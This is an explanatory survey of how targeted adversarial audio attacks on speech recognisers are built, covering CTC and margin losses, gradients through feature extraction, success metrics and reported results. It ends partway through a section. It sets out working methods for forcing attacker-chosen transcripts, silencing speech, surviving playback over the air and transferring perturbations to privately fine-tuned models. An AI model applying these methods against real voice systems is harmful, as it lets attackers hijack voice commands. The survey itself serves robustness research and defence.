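# Loss functions and distortion metrics in audio adversarial examples against speech recognisers

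## How an optimisation attack on a speech recogniser is set up

An audio adversarial example is a recording that someone has altered slightly so that a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text, outputs a different sentence from the one spoken. A person still hears the original sentence, perhaps with a little noise. If x is the original waveform and δ is the perturbation, the signal that the attacker adds to it, then the adversarial example is x + δ. Optimisation attacks find δ through many small corrections, much as training finds the weights of a neural network, except that the weights stay fixed and the audio changes. The attacker chooses these corrections using an attack loss, which falls as the recogniser's output approaches the attacker's text, and a distortion metric, which measures how much the altered audio differs from the original.

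A targeted attack must produce one chosen text, whereas an untargeted attack only has to make the transcription wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2018) thought untargeted attacks were usually uninteresting, because an attacker gains little when "test sentence" is transcribed as "test sentense". Most later attacks adapt the method in their paper, *Audio Adversarial Examples*, which assumes a white-box attacker who knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker has to query the system, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target.

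### From waveform to text

Digital audio is a list of numbers called samples. At 16 kHz, the usual sampling rate in this literature, one second of sound has 16,000 samples, each a signed 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, and the attacker may change all of them.

Most recognisers first cut the waveform into short slices called frames and compute how much energy each frame has at each frequency. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, which used 50 frames a second and a transform called the Mel-frequency cepstrum, which summarises the spectrum compactly on a scale that roughly follows human pitch perception. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then gave each frame a probability for each of 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, and a blank (ε) that adds no character.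 The five-second clip therefore produces 250 frames and 7,000 probabilities, which must still be converted into text.

An alignment assigns one symbol to every frame. The decoder turns it into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks (ε), so a a b ε ε b becomes "abb". Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame and converts the resulting alignment to text. Beam-search decoding keeps several candidate texts and chooses the most likely, adding up the probabilities of all the alignments it has found for each.

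Greedy decoding and beam search can produce different outputs even when the input is only two frames long. If each frame has probability 0.6 for the blank (ε) and 0.4 for "a", greedy decoding picks two blanks, an alignment with probability 0.36, and outputs nothing. But three alignments reduce to "a" (a a, a ε and ε a), with probabilities 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24. These sum to 0.64, so a beam search that keeps all three outputs "a". A perturbation δ tuned against one decoder therefore may not work against the other.

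### Three output designs

DeepSpeech is trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method that teaches a network to output symbol probabilities for each frame without labels marking where each letter falls in the recording. The natural loss for attacking it is the same CTC loss used in training, which is computed from the summed probability of every alignment that reduces to the target text. Given the audio, CTC models treat the output at each frame as independent of the outputs at other frames. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) links CTC models to linguistic mistakes, which is why many CTC systems add an external language model during decoding.

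Hybrid recognisers are older and have more parts. A neural network scores sound states, which are pieces of speech sounds in a given context. A hidden Markov model (a statistical model of which state can follow which) and a word graph then turn the scores into text. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked a hybrid recogniser built with the open-source toolkit Kaldi. Its decoder searches for the best path through a graph that combines grammar, pronunciation lexicon and sound context. Because the network doesn't output letters or words, the attacker has to target a sequence of sound states, one per frame (Kaldi indexes them by numbers called pdf-ids), that the graph search will turn into the wanted words.

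Attention models have an encoder that processes the whole recording and a decoder that outputs the text one token at a time, a token being a character, word piece or word. Each token depends on those before it, and none is assigned to a particular frame. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked such a model, Lingvo, using the cross-entropy of the target tokens, the same loss used to train it. Transducers combine features of attention models and CTC. They keep the blank symbol and sum over alignments, as *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023) explains, but drop CTC's independence assumption because a second network takes the previous symbols as input and acts as a language model, as *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014) describes it.

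The recogniser's output stage determines which loss the attack uses, whatever the rest of the network looks like. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) pairs the same kind of speech encoder with either a single linear layer trained on the CTC loss or a Transformer decoder that outputs tokens. *GhostPrefix* (2026), which attacks 13 current open models by placing a short adversarial clip before the speech, uses the CTC loss on the first version and cross-entropy on the second. It likewise uses the CTC loss on wav2vec 2.0, a CTC model, and cross-entropy on OpenAI's Whisper, an attention model.

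Most open recognisers now use attention decoders, but many still use CTC. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counted 32 Transformer decoders, 12 decoders taken from large language models, 26 CTC outputs and 8 transducers among open models as of March 2026. Their tally has no category for hybrids. The best CTC model ranked 34th for accuracy but transcribed about five times as fast as the top-ranked model.

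The recogniser's design also matters to an attacker without white-box access. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that under four black-box attacks prepared on CTC models, the error rate of Whisper's small version stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its clean-audio level.

### The smallest change that gives the target

Let C(x) be the text that the recogniser outputs for x, t the target text, and D(δ) the chosen distortion metric. The attacker wants to

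minimise D(δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t,

with every sample of x + δ inside the 16-bit range, which clipping takes care of.

Gradient descent cannot work on this constraint directly. It requires a slope that shows, for each sample, whether a small change would bring the constraint nearer. But as δ changes slightly, the text output by C stays the same until it jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle in attacking a defence that compares finished transcripts, and also uses a smooth substitute.

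The derivation of that substitute comes from work on images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) first replaces the yes-or-no constraint with a function that is zero or below exactly when the classifier outputs the target, and then moves this function out of the constraint and into the quantity to minimise. In the notation for audio, the result is

minimise D(δ) + c · loss(x + δ, t),

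where c is a positive constant. For a suitable c, the best solution of this weighted sum is also the best solution of the constrained problem. In practice descent finds only an approximation, because the loss of a neural network is not convex, a limit that *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had already conceded for its own version of the sum.

A one-variable example shows the effect of c. Suppose the distortion is δ², the loss is (10 − δ)², and the recogniser outputs the target text once δ reaches 3. The weighted sum δ² + c(10 − δ)² is smallest at δ = 10c/(1 + c). With c = 0.1, δ is 0.91 and the attack fails. With c = 0.43, δ is 3.0, which is just enough. Raising c to 1 gives δ = 5, and raising it to 10 gives δ = 9.1. The attack succeeds in both cases, but with more distortion than it needs.

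*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found the same shape on pictures of handwritten digits. Below c = 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes than necessary. Searching for the smallest c that works came within 5% of the best distortion in 70% of cases. (Those values of c mean nothing for audio, where samples run to tens of thousands and not from 0 to 1.)

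The other replacement fixes a limit on the perturbation and puts all the effort into the loss:

minimise loss(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A size limit is easy to enforce, unlike a transcript. After each step, the attacker clips any sample of δ that has gone past ε back to the limit. If the limit is 100 and a step takes a sample from 97 to 107, the attacker resets it to 100. In the toy case, this puts δ at the limit, so ε = 2 fails, ε = 3 just succeeds, and ε = 5 gives the same answer as c = 1. Raising ε therefore works like raising c. It makes success easier but allows more noise than the attack needs, so Qin and colleagues start with a large ε and lower it step by step.

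They also measured how much a looser bound helps perturbations designed to survive the echoes of simulated rooms. After finding a bound at which the attack first worked, they widened it by 300 in one run and by 400 in another. The share of exact matches to the target was 62.96% in the first run and 64.64% in the second, a small gain on a test of 100 recordings.

Many attacks combine the two forms. Carlini and Wagner found that minimising the weighted sum tended to oscillate around a solution when the metric depended only on the largest sample of δ. They instead minimised the summed squares of δ plus c times the loss, under a cap on peak level. Each time they found a solution, they lowered the cap and continued until they could find no more. Eight years later, Pizarro and colleagues used nearly the same objective against CTC, recurrent attention, Transformer and Whisper models.

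Papers put the constant on different terms, which makes them easy to misread. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) follows Qin and colleagues in putting the weight, α, on the distortion term. A higher α makes the perturbation quieter and the attack harder, the reverse of a higher c. Both groups raise α during the attack after successes and lower it after a longer run of failures.

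### Gradients through feature extraction

The loss sits at the far end of the recogniser and the attacker controls samples at the near end, so the gradient has to travel back through the conversion from waveform to spectrum as well as through the network. Earlier attackers had worked on the features and then tried to invert them into sound. Schönherr and colleagues avoided the inversion by treating the conversion as four extra layers at the front of the network, each with a simple derivative:

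1. Framing multiplies each sample of a frame by a fixed window weight w(n), so the derivative is w(n).
2. The Fourier transform gives, for each frequency k, a complex number X that is a weighted sum of the N samples in the frame. The derivative for sample n is its weight, e^(−i2πkn/N).
3. The squared magnitude is Re(X)² + Im(X)², with derivatives 2·Re(X) and 2·Im(X), which they handle separately.
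4. The logarithm of the squared magnitude has the derivative 1/|X|².

By the chain rule, the product of these derivatives is the rate at which a feature changes with a sample. For example, a frame might have four samples, (3, 1, 1, 1), with no window applied. At frequency k = 1, the transform gives X = 2, the squared magnitude is 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.386. For the first sample, the product is 1 × 1 × (2 × 2) × 1/4 = 1, so adding 0.1 to that sample should raise the feature by about 0.1; the actual rise is 0.098.

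If the frame is instead nearly flat, (1.2, 1, 1, 1), X is only 0.2 and the same chain gives a gradient of 10. The logarithm makes features far more sensitive at frequencies where the recording has little energy. It also makes the gradient less accurate, since adding 0.1 raises the feature by 0.81 rather than the 1.0 the gradient implies.

This curvature is one reason the attacks take thousands of small steps. Carlini and Wagner tried the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient and works well on images. On speech, the loss fell at first and then levelled off well short of the target. They attributed this to the non-linearity of the feature extraction and of the recurrent layers behind it. The single step could still spoil a transcription, so the method remained usable for untargeted attacks.

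Whisper computes a logarithmic spectrum, but some current recognisers, such as wav2vec 2.0 and the related HuBERT, have no fixed spectral stage. They process the raw waveform with a learned convolutional network, so the gradient passes through more trained layers instead.

### Success rate and word error rate

The strictest test of a targeted attack is an exact match. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the output contained no misspelling and no extra character, and the success rate is the share of attacks that pass. The gentler measure is the word error rate (WER). It counts the substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I that separate the output from a reference text of N words:

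WER = (S + D + I) / N.

If the target is "open the front door now" and the recogniser outputs "open the front floor now", the word error rate (WER) is 1/5, or 20%, and the attack has failed.

WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no limit. If the target is "stop" and the output is "please do not stop", three insertions over one target word give a WER of 300%. This happens in real attacks when the recogniser still transcribes the original speech alongside the target text. Schönherr and colleagues measured an average WER of 138.21% on speech when they held the perturbation most tightly to the limits of hearing. Some individual attacks still succeeded under that setting, which the average does not show.

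Whether a high or low WER indicates a successful attack depends on the reference text. In a targeted attack, the reference is the attacker's text, so a low WER is good for the attacker. In an untargeted attack, the reference is the true transcript, and *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Neural Network-Based Voice Processing Systems* (2021) interprets a higher WER as a stronger attack.

A low word error rate (WER) does not imply a high success rate, because one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as a failure. On unattacked recordings, Lingvo had a WER of 4.47%, but Qin and colleagues found that it got only 58.6% of the sentences entirely right.

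Attacks with nearly the same WER can have very different success rates, because an attack succeeds only if the whole transcript matches the target. Pizarro and colleagues made 100 adversarial examples for each model at one numerical precision and then ran the recogniser at another. The WER against the target was 25.72% for a CTC model in one such mismatch and 24.90% for a Transformer model in another. The CTC model's errors were spread thinly over 83 outputs, while the Transformer's were concentrated in 35, so the success rates were 17% and 65% respectively.

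## The CTC loss as an attack objective

A CTC recogniser such as DeepSpeech outputs a probability for every symbol in every frame. The attacker's target is a line of text that doesn't specify which letter belongs in which frame. The CTC loss, introduced in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves and colleagues, 2006), compares the probabilities with the text without needing that alignment. Carlini and Wagner kept the formula and replaced the true transcript with the attacker's text.

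### The blank, the alignments and the loss

The blank (ε) lets the network give no output in a frame, as *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) describes, and also separates double letters. The decoder merges repeats before it deletes blanks, so h e l l o reduces to "helo", and only an alignment with a blank between the two l's, such as h e l ε l o, gives "hello".

Write y_i(k) for the probability of symbol k in frame i, and Π(t) for the set of all alignments, one symbol per frame, that reduce to the target text t. CTC treats the frames as independent once the audio is given, so the probability of a single alignment π is a product over the frames:

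Pr(π) = y₁(π₁) · y₂(π₂) · … · y_T(π_T),

where T is the number of frames. The probability of the text is the sum of Pr(π) over every alignment in Π(t), and the loss is its negative logarithm:

CTC loss = −log Pr(t | f(x)),

where f(x) is the network's output for the audio x. The loss is 0 when the target has probability 1, 0.69 when it has probability 0.5 (with natural logarithms, as throughout this section), and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

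Take a recogniser with only the symbols a, b and blank, a clip of three frames, and the target "ab". Suppose the network outputs these probabilities:

| | a | b | blank (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Frame 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Frame 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Five alignments reduce to "ab":

- a a b: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108
- a b b: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108
- a ε b: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144
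- a b ε: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054
- ε a b: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054

They sum to 0.468, so the loss is −log 0.468 = 0.76.

### Summing the alignments without listing them

A real clip has too many alignments to list. For a clip of T frames and a text of U letters with no doubled letters, *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives the number of alignments as the binomial coefficient "T + U choose T − U". This is 5 for the toy case, but about 10⁶² for a five-second DeepSpeech clip of 250 frames and a 30-letter target.

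Dynamic programming avoids this by storing the answers to smaller problems and using them to solve the full one. Two alignments that have reached the same point in the target at the same frame have the same possible continuations, so the algorithm can add their probabilities and keep only the sum. To track the position, it adds a blank at each end of the target and between its letters, so "ab" becomes ε, a, ε, b, ε.

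At each new frame an alignment can stay at its position in the list or move on by one. It can move on by two if that skips a blank between two different letters. It can never skip a letter, or the blank between two identical letters. The value at each position is the sum of the values at the positions it could have come from, multiplied by the new frame's probability for the symbol there:

| Position in the list | After frame 1 | After frame 2 | After frame 3 |
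|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.036 |
| a | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.039 |
| ε | 0 | 0.24 | 0.153 |
| b | 0 | 0.18 | 0.414 |
| ε | 0 | 0 | 0.054 |

For example, an alignment that is at b in frame 3 was at a, the middle blank or b in frame 2, so the total probability for b in frame 3 is (0.27 + 0.24 + 0.18) × 0.6 = 0.414. An alignment may end on the last letter or the blank after it, so the target's total probability is 0.414 + 0.054 = 0.468, the same as before. The 30-letter target needs a table of 61 positions by 250 frames, or 15,250 entries. Every entry is computed from sums and products, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each frame's probabilities and, through them, each audio sample.

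### Success comes before zero loss

If the loss is zero, the target has probability 1. Every alignment with nonzero probability then reduces to the target, including the most likely one. Zero loss therefore guarantees success, but an attack can succeed while the loss is still well above zero. In the toy case the loss is 0.76, and greedy decoding already picks a, ε, b and outputs "ab". A beam search that keeps every candidate also outputs "ab", because the next most likely outputs, "a" and "b", have a probability of only 0.192 each.

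Gradient descent does not stop there. The slope of the CTC loss with respect to the network's raw score for a symbol, before the scores become probabilities, is

y_i(k) − γ_i(k),

where γ_i(k) is the share of the target's probability that comes from alignments with symbol k in frame i. In frame 1, alignments that start with a contribute 0.414 of the 0.468, a share of 0.88. The network gives a only 0.60, so the slope is −0.28 and the next step raises a further, though a was already the likeliest symbol in that frame.

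Suppose the attacker continues until frame 1 has probability 0.8 for "a" and 0.1 for the blank. The target's probability rises to 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.56, but the transcript is still "ab". This drop of 0.20 in the loss reduces the second term of the weighted sum ‖δ‖² + c · loss by 0.20c, so the optimiser will add up to that much squared distortion even though the transcript doesn't change.

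On DeepSpeech the gap between success and zero loss is much wider. For one clip that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the transcript matched the target once the loss fell below 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. That can be enough because the remaining probability is spread over so many other texts that each can have even less.

"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" first uses the CTC loss alone, which can keep falling as the attack strengthens symbols that are already decoded correctly. The result is still adversarial, but louder than necessary. Lowering the cap on peak level after each success removes some of the excess. The paper then adds a second stage with a margin loss, which stops decreasing for each frame once the target symbol has the highest score.

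The extra distortion can be useful, however, because an example that only just succeeds is fragile. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to disturb ordinary recordings could destroy the target transcript. The perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder to survive noise at −30 dB, and about 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression. They made examples that survived compression by computing the gradient of the CTC loss as if MP3 left the audio unchanged. The individual steps were probably wrong, but they averaged out to a useful direction.

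Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, had a different reason to continue after success, which was to find perturbations that would also work on models they had not attacked. They found that perturbations made with a fixed noise limit and a fixed number of steps transferred much better than those made with the usual shrinking limit.

### What the loss achieved on DeepSpeech

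Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips of Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, and gave each one 10 wrong target texts chosen at random. They ran Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size, for up to 5,000 steps on each of the 1,000 pairs. Every attack produced the target text exactly. The perturbation's peak was on average 31 dB below that of the speech, with a 95% interval of 15 to 45 dB below.

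Each target had to be short enough to fit the clip. An alignment has one symbol per frame, so DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second of audio. Double letters lower this limit because each pair needs an extra frame for the blank between them. A target that is too long has no alignments, so its loss is infinite.

Within that limit, each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB of distortion. Forty more characters would add about 4 dB, which is small beside the 30 dB spread between individual attacks. A longer original phrase made the attack easier. The two effects roughly cancelled, though Carlini and Wagner could not establish this with statistical confidence.

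They explained the advantage of long originals by looking at silence. An empty target has only one alignment, a blank in every frame, so the CTC loss is just the sum of −log y_i(ε) over the frames. In the toy case the probability is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.036 and the loss is 3.3. The unmodified attack could produce the empty text on DeepSpeech. With a loss that accepted spaces as well as blanks, they could silence any phrase at a distortion below −45 dB, far less than a new sentence required. In a long recording, the attacker can silence the sounds that do not fit and keep those that nearly do, whereas a short one forces the attacker to create new sounds.

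Music contains even less that the attack can reuse. When it started from five-second clips of classical music, the attack still reached its targets, but it ran for 20,000 steps and the mean distortion rose to −20 dB.

Generating one example took about an hour on a single NVIDIA 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card of the time, and processing ten together cut this to a few minutes per example.

### Why one gradient step is not enough

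The fast gradient sign method moves every sample once, by the same amount η, in the direction that lowers the loss:

x′ = x − η · sign(∇ loss).

Carlini and Wagner examined why a single gradient-sign step fails for targeted attacks on speech by measuring the CTC loss along two lines from the same recording. One line led to an adversarial example they had already found, and the other went equally far in the gradient-sign direction. Near the recording, the loss fell faster along the gradient-sign line, but it then levelled off. Along the other line, it kept falling past 10 until the audio was transcribed as the target text. The gradient at the recording did not point to this solution, even though it was within the distance tested. An iterative attack reaches it because it recomputes the gradient after every step.

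A single gradient step can be enough for an untargeted attack, which raises the CTC loss of the true transcript. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) applied this step to a CTC network, alongside related attacks on an attention decoder, and reports word error rates of up to 90%. Recent untargeted attacks usually repeat the step many times and clip the result to a noise limit after each one, a procedure called projected gradient descent.

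### The need for a CTC output

The CTC loss requires a probability for every symbol, including a blank, in every frame. Whisper has no such output. Some attention models do, because their developers train the encoder with the CTC loss and the decoder on tokens. However, attacking the CTC output does not give the attacker control of the decoder.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, tested this with a recurrent model. They used its encoder alone as a CTC recogniser, made targeted adversarial examples against it, and gave these to the full model, in which an attention decoder follows the same encoder. The word error rate (WER) against the target text was 85.8%, so the full model produced almost none of the target sentence. Untargeted examples transferred easily, with a WER of 121% against the true transcript. Disrupting the shared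 encoder was enough to ruin the output of both models, but the perturbations that made the CTC layer output a chosen sentence did not make the attention decoder output it.

### The decoder can overrule the loss

The CTC loss measures the probability of the target summed over all its alignments. Greedy decoding considers only the single most likely alignment, so a lower loss can come with a worse result. In the two-frame example from the previous section, the text "a" has a probability of 0.64 and a CTC loss of 0.45, yet greedy decoding outputs nothing. The three-frame example succeeds despite a higher loss of 0.76. If a decoder always finds the most likely text, any loss below 0.69 guarantees success, because the target then has more than half of the probability, but no such threshold exists for greedy decoding. Greedy decoding usually finds the most likely text when one alignment has most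 of the probability. Hannun notes that such a dominant alignment is common in CTC models but not certain.

A language model, which rates how plausible a text is as language, adds a term that the CTC loss leaves out altogether. Hannun gives the usual rule, in which the decoder looks for the text that maximises

Pr(text | audio) × Pr_LM(text)^w × (a bonus for length),

where w sets the weight of the language model. In the three-frame example, "ab" has 0.468 from the audio and "a" has 0.192. Suppose the language model rates "a" ten times as likely as "ab", w is 0.5, and there is no length bonus. Then "a" gains a factor of √10, or 3.16, relative to "ab", and wins by 0.61 to 0.468. The attack fails although the CTC loss hasn't changed. An attacker who chooses an everyday sentence could benefit from the same term, since it would favour the target over garbled alternatives.

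Published success rates therefore depend on the decoder as well as the network. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Szurley and Kolter, 2019) used greedy decoding for its attacks on a version of DeepSpeech, and Olivier and Raj used no external language model.

### CTC models since DeepSpeech

Newer CTC recognisers replace DeepSpeech's recurrent layers with Transformers, which relate all parts of a recording to one another through attention, or with Conformers, which add convolutions to the Transformer. Many, including wav2vec 2.0, first undergo self-supervised pretraining, in which they learn from large amounts of untranscribed speech. The attack has changed much less than the recognisers. For example, *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) still attacks DeepSpeech by minimising ‖δ‖² plus c times the CTC loss.

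The table lists white-box, targeted attacks on audio files, all judged by exact match. A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means less noise. The first row uses a different measure of distortion, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Experiment | CTC model | Success rate | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | DeepSpeech | 100% | −31 dB, peak to peak |
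| Szurley and Kolter | DeepSpeech | 100% | 27.9 dB SNR |
| Olivier and Raj | Recurrent (LSTM) | 91% | 23 dB SNR |
| Olivier and Raj | Transformer | 100% | 40 dB SNR |
| Olivier and Raj | wav2vec 2.0, three versions | 100% | 32–35 dB SNR |
| Fang and colleagues, own attack | Conformer | 100% | 37.15 dB SNR |
| Fang and colleagues, rerun of the 2018 attack | Conformer | 44.44% | 15.82 dB SNR |

The early success rate holds on wav2vec 2.0. Olivier and Raj ran the 2018 method for 5,000 steps on 100 utterances from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks, and chose for each utterance whichever of three target sentences was closest in length. The attack succeeded completely against all three versions of wav2vec 2.0, and with less noise than against the older recurrent design. However, the Transformers resisted 100 steps of untargeted projected gradient descent better than the recurrent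 models did. Olivier and Raj could not explain this reversal, but it shows that a single attack is not enough to establish that one of these designs is more robust than another.

The Conformer results are harder to interpret. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings in which two voices speak different short commands at once, such as "open the door" and "play music". The attack makes the recogniser transcribe only one of them. It combines the CTC loss with a term that keeps the audio's spectrum close to that of the chosen command and another that keeps the perturbation small. It succeeded in all 90 trials within 500 steps, but the chosen command was already audible, so the attack only had to suppress the other voice. That is closer to Carlini and Wagner's silencing task than to making the recogniser output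 a new sentence.

The rerun of the 2018 attack had a harder task than Fang and colleagues' own attack. It started from clips only a few words long that contained just the unwanted command, and it had to produce the other command. Fang and colleagues do not say how many steps they allowed it. Its 44.44% success rate is therefore weak evidence that a Conformer resists the CTC loss. The 100% success rate of their own attack is also weak evidence that an attacker can make a Conformer output any text.

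Olivier, Abdullah and Raj's success rates on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also look lower, but they used a different measure and task. They report 88.0% and 87.2% at about 30 dB SNR, calculated as one minus the WER against the target, which counts words rather than whole sentences. The same perturbation had to fool both models, and they kept the version with the lowest loss on a third model. When they attacked one model at a time for 1,000 steps and counted characters, five of seven pretrained models scored above 94%. The largest HuBERT scored 88%, and a large wav2vec 2.0 pretrained only on LibriSpeech scored 67%.

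Olivier, Abdullah and Raj's main finding was that targeted attacks had begun to transfer between models. Earlier work on DeepSpeech-type models had found that a targeted example made for one network failed on another, even when both had the same training settings and random starting point. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj's examples achieved 50% to 81% word-level success on six pretrained models that had not been used to make them, but less than 8% on four models without self-supervised pretraining. In their ablation, transfer required pretraining in both the model used to build the attack and the model attacked.

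Many organisations fine-tune a public model on their own data and keep the result private, but an attacker can use the public model to build perturbations that also work on the private one. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) built untargeted perturbations, which aim to corrupt the transcript rather than produce a chosen one, on the public versions of four models. Two of these, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS (Meta's multilingual recogniser), use the CTC loss, and the other two are versions of Whisper. On versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, the perturbations raised the average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%, within a noise limit of 27 dB SNR. The paper's proposed fine-tuning defence reduced the WER under attack to 27.8%.

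*Hearing the Unspoken* also raises the CTC loss of the true transcript, but for live speech. The attacker hears the first few seconds, a language model predicts what the speaker will say next, and a trained network generates a perturbation for the following three seconds. On wav2vec 2.0, this raised the WER from about 2% to 35.6% at 20 dB SNR. With no processing delay imposed, the attack even outperformed projected gradient descent on the complete recording, which suggests that this baseline was far from the strongest possible attack.

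The early success rates clearly do not hold outside the exact conditions the attacker optimised for. Pizarro and colleagues ran the 2018 attack for 4,000 steps on several models, including a CTC model built on wav2vec 2.0. They found that attacks are less likely to succeed when the recogniser runs at a different numerical precision from the one used in the optimisation. An attacker who expects this can average the loss over all the precisions the defender might use. Similarly, to make the example work over the air, an attacker can sum the loss over many simulated rooms.

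Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, optimised each example across more than 700 rooms, stopping only when wav2vec 2.0 output the exact target in every one. He then played each example ten times through a portable speaker and recorded it with a laptop. With the CTC loss alone, none of the ten recordings matched the target, and the WER was 44%. When he also penalised sound above the masking threshold and gradually strengthened the penalty, four of ten matched and the WER fell to 9%, though the perturbation was still audible as noise.

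He had expected a penalty on the perturbation to weaken the attack. The extra optimisation may explain why it did not. The first version stopped at its first complete success after one hour, while the second continued to lower the CTC loss for 11.5 hours. His experiment changed the penalty and the running time together, so it cannot separate their effects.

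## Margin and other losses that stop when the target is reached

Suppose the attacker wants "ABCD" and the recogniser outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but strengthening A, B and C also lowers the CTC loss. Carlini and Wagner use this example to motivate the margin loss, which ignores the letters that already match.

The clip in the table below has four frames, one for each letter of the target "ABCD". This allows only one alignment, so the CTC loss is −log p summed over the frames, where p is the probability of each frame's target symbol.

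| Frame | Target symbol | p | Strongest rival | −log p | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 3 | C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 4 | D | 0.3 | 0.5 (X) | 1.20 | 0.2 |

The CTC loss is 2.76, and more than half of it (1.56) comes from frames where the target symbol already leads.

### The margin loss and its misprint

The margin loss in the last column compares the target symbol of each frame with its strongest competitor:

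margin loss = max(highest rival score − target score, 0).

The loss for the clip is the sum over all frames, here 0.2. Only frame 4 contributes, so the gradient raises D and lowers X without targeting the other letters. Once D leads X by, say, 0.41 to 0.39, the margin loss is zero and the optimiser can only improve the result by making the perturbation quieter. The CTC loss would still be 2.45. A loss that is flat on one side of a threshold and slopes on the other is called a hinge. Some later attacks use a hinge to penalise only the sound above the masking threshold.

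The formula printed in the paper, max(target score − highest rival score, 0), has its two terms reversed. The same reversal appears in the Carlini and Wagner text published in the IEEE workshop proceedings. Applied to the table, the printed version gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. Minimising it would weaken A, B and C and leave X in place. It also contradicts the paper's next sentence, according to which the optimiser gains nothing further once the target symbol is ahead. Only the corrected order fits their description and results.

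A lead of 0.41 to 0.39 is easy to lose. An attacker who wants a larger lead can replace the 0 in the formula with −κ, so that the loss keeps falling until the target symbol leads by κ. This makes the example more robust but also makes the perturbation louder.

### Fixing the alignment first

The margin loss needs a target symbol for every frame, which the target text alone does not supply. (Attacks on hybrid recognisers get theirs from forced alignment, which fits the sound states of a text to a recording.) In principle an attacker could try every alignment and keep the quietest result, but there are far too many. Carlini and Wagner use two steps instead:

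1. They minimise the CTC loss until they have an adversarial example x₀, and read off the likeliest symbol in each frame. This gives an alignment π that reduces to the target text.
2. They hold π fixed, start again from δ = x₀ − x, and minimise ‖δ‖² + Σ c_i · (margin loss of frame i), still under a cap on peak level.

The margin loss is zero in every frame at the start of the second step because the alignment π came from x₀. At first, only the distortion term has a nonzero gradient, and it shrinks the perturbation δ until the target symbol in some frame no longer has the highest score. The margin loss in that frame then becomes positive and opposes further shrinking there, while δ can keep shrinking elsewhere.

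Fixing π prevents the attack from using any other alignment of the same text. In the three-frame example from the previous section, greedy decoding outputs "ab" through the alignment a ε b. If the attacker had fixed a a b, the margin loss would be 0.1, because the blank leads a by 0.4 to 0.3 in the second frame. The optimiser would keep changing the audio although the transcript was already right. Starting from an alignment that the recogniser has already produced avoids this problem, but a quieter solution may still exist under an alignment that the first step did not find.

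### What the separate weights save

Some characters are harder to produce than others. A single constant c for the whole clip has to be large enough for the hardest character, which makes it larger than necessary for the rest. Carlini and Wagner therefore give each frame its own weight c_i.

A hinge reaches zero at the same point whatever its weight, so the benefit of giving each frame its own weight is not obvious. Take a frame with the objective δ² + c · max(1 − δ, 0), where the attack succeeds at δ = 1 and any c of 2 or more puts the minimum at that point. Suppose a harder frame requires c = 200 and both frames share that weight. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 then moves the easy frame from δ = 0.99 to 2.97 in one step, and the distortion term needs 54 more steps to bring it back to 1. With c = 3, the same step ends at 1.0002. In this example, separate weights reduce overshoot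 and the time spent undoing it. In a real recogniser, neighbouring frames share samples and context, so a large update to an easy frame can also disturb the others.

The paper gives no rule for choosing the weights c_i. It also doesn't report results for the margin loss with a single constant, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the weights.

### Seven decibels, under greedy decoding

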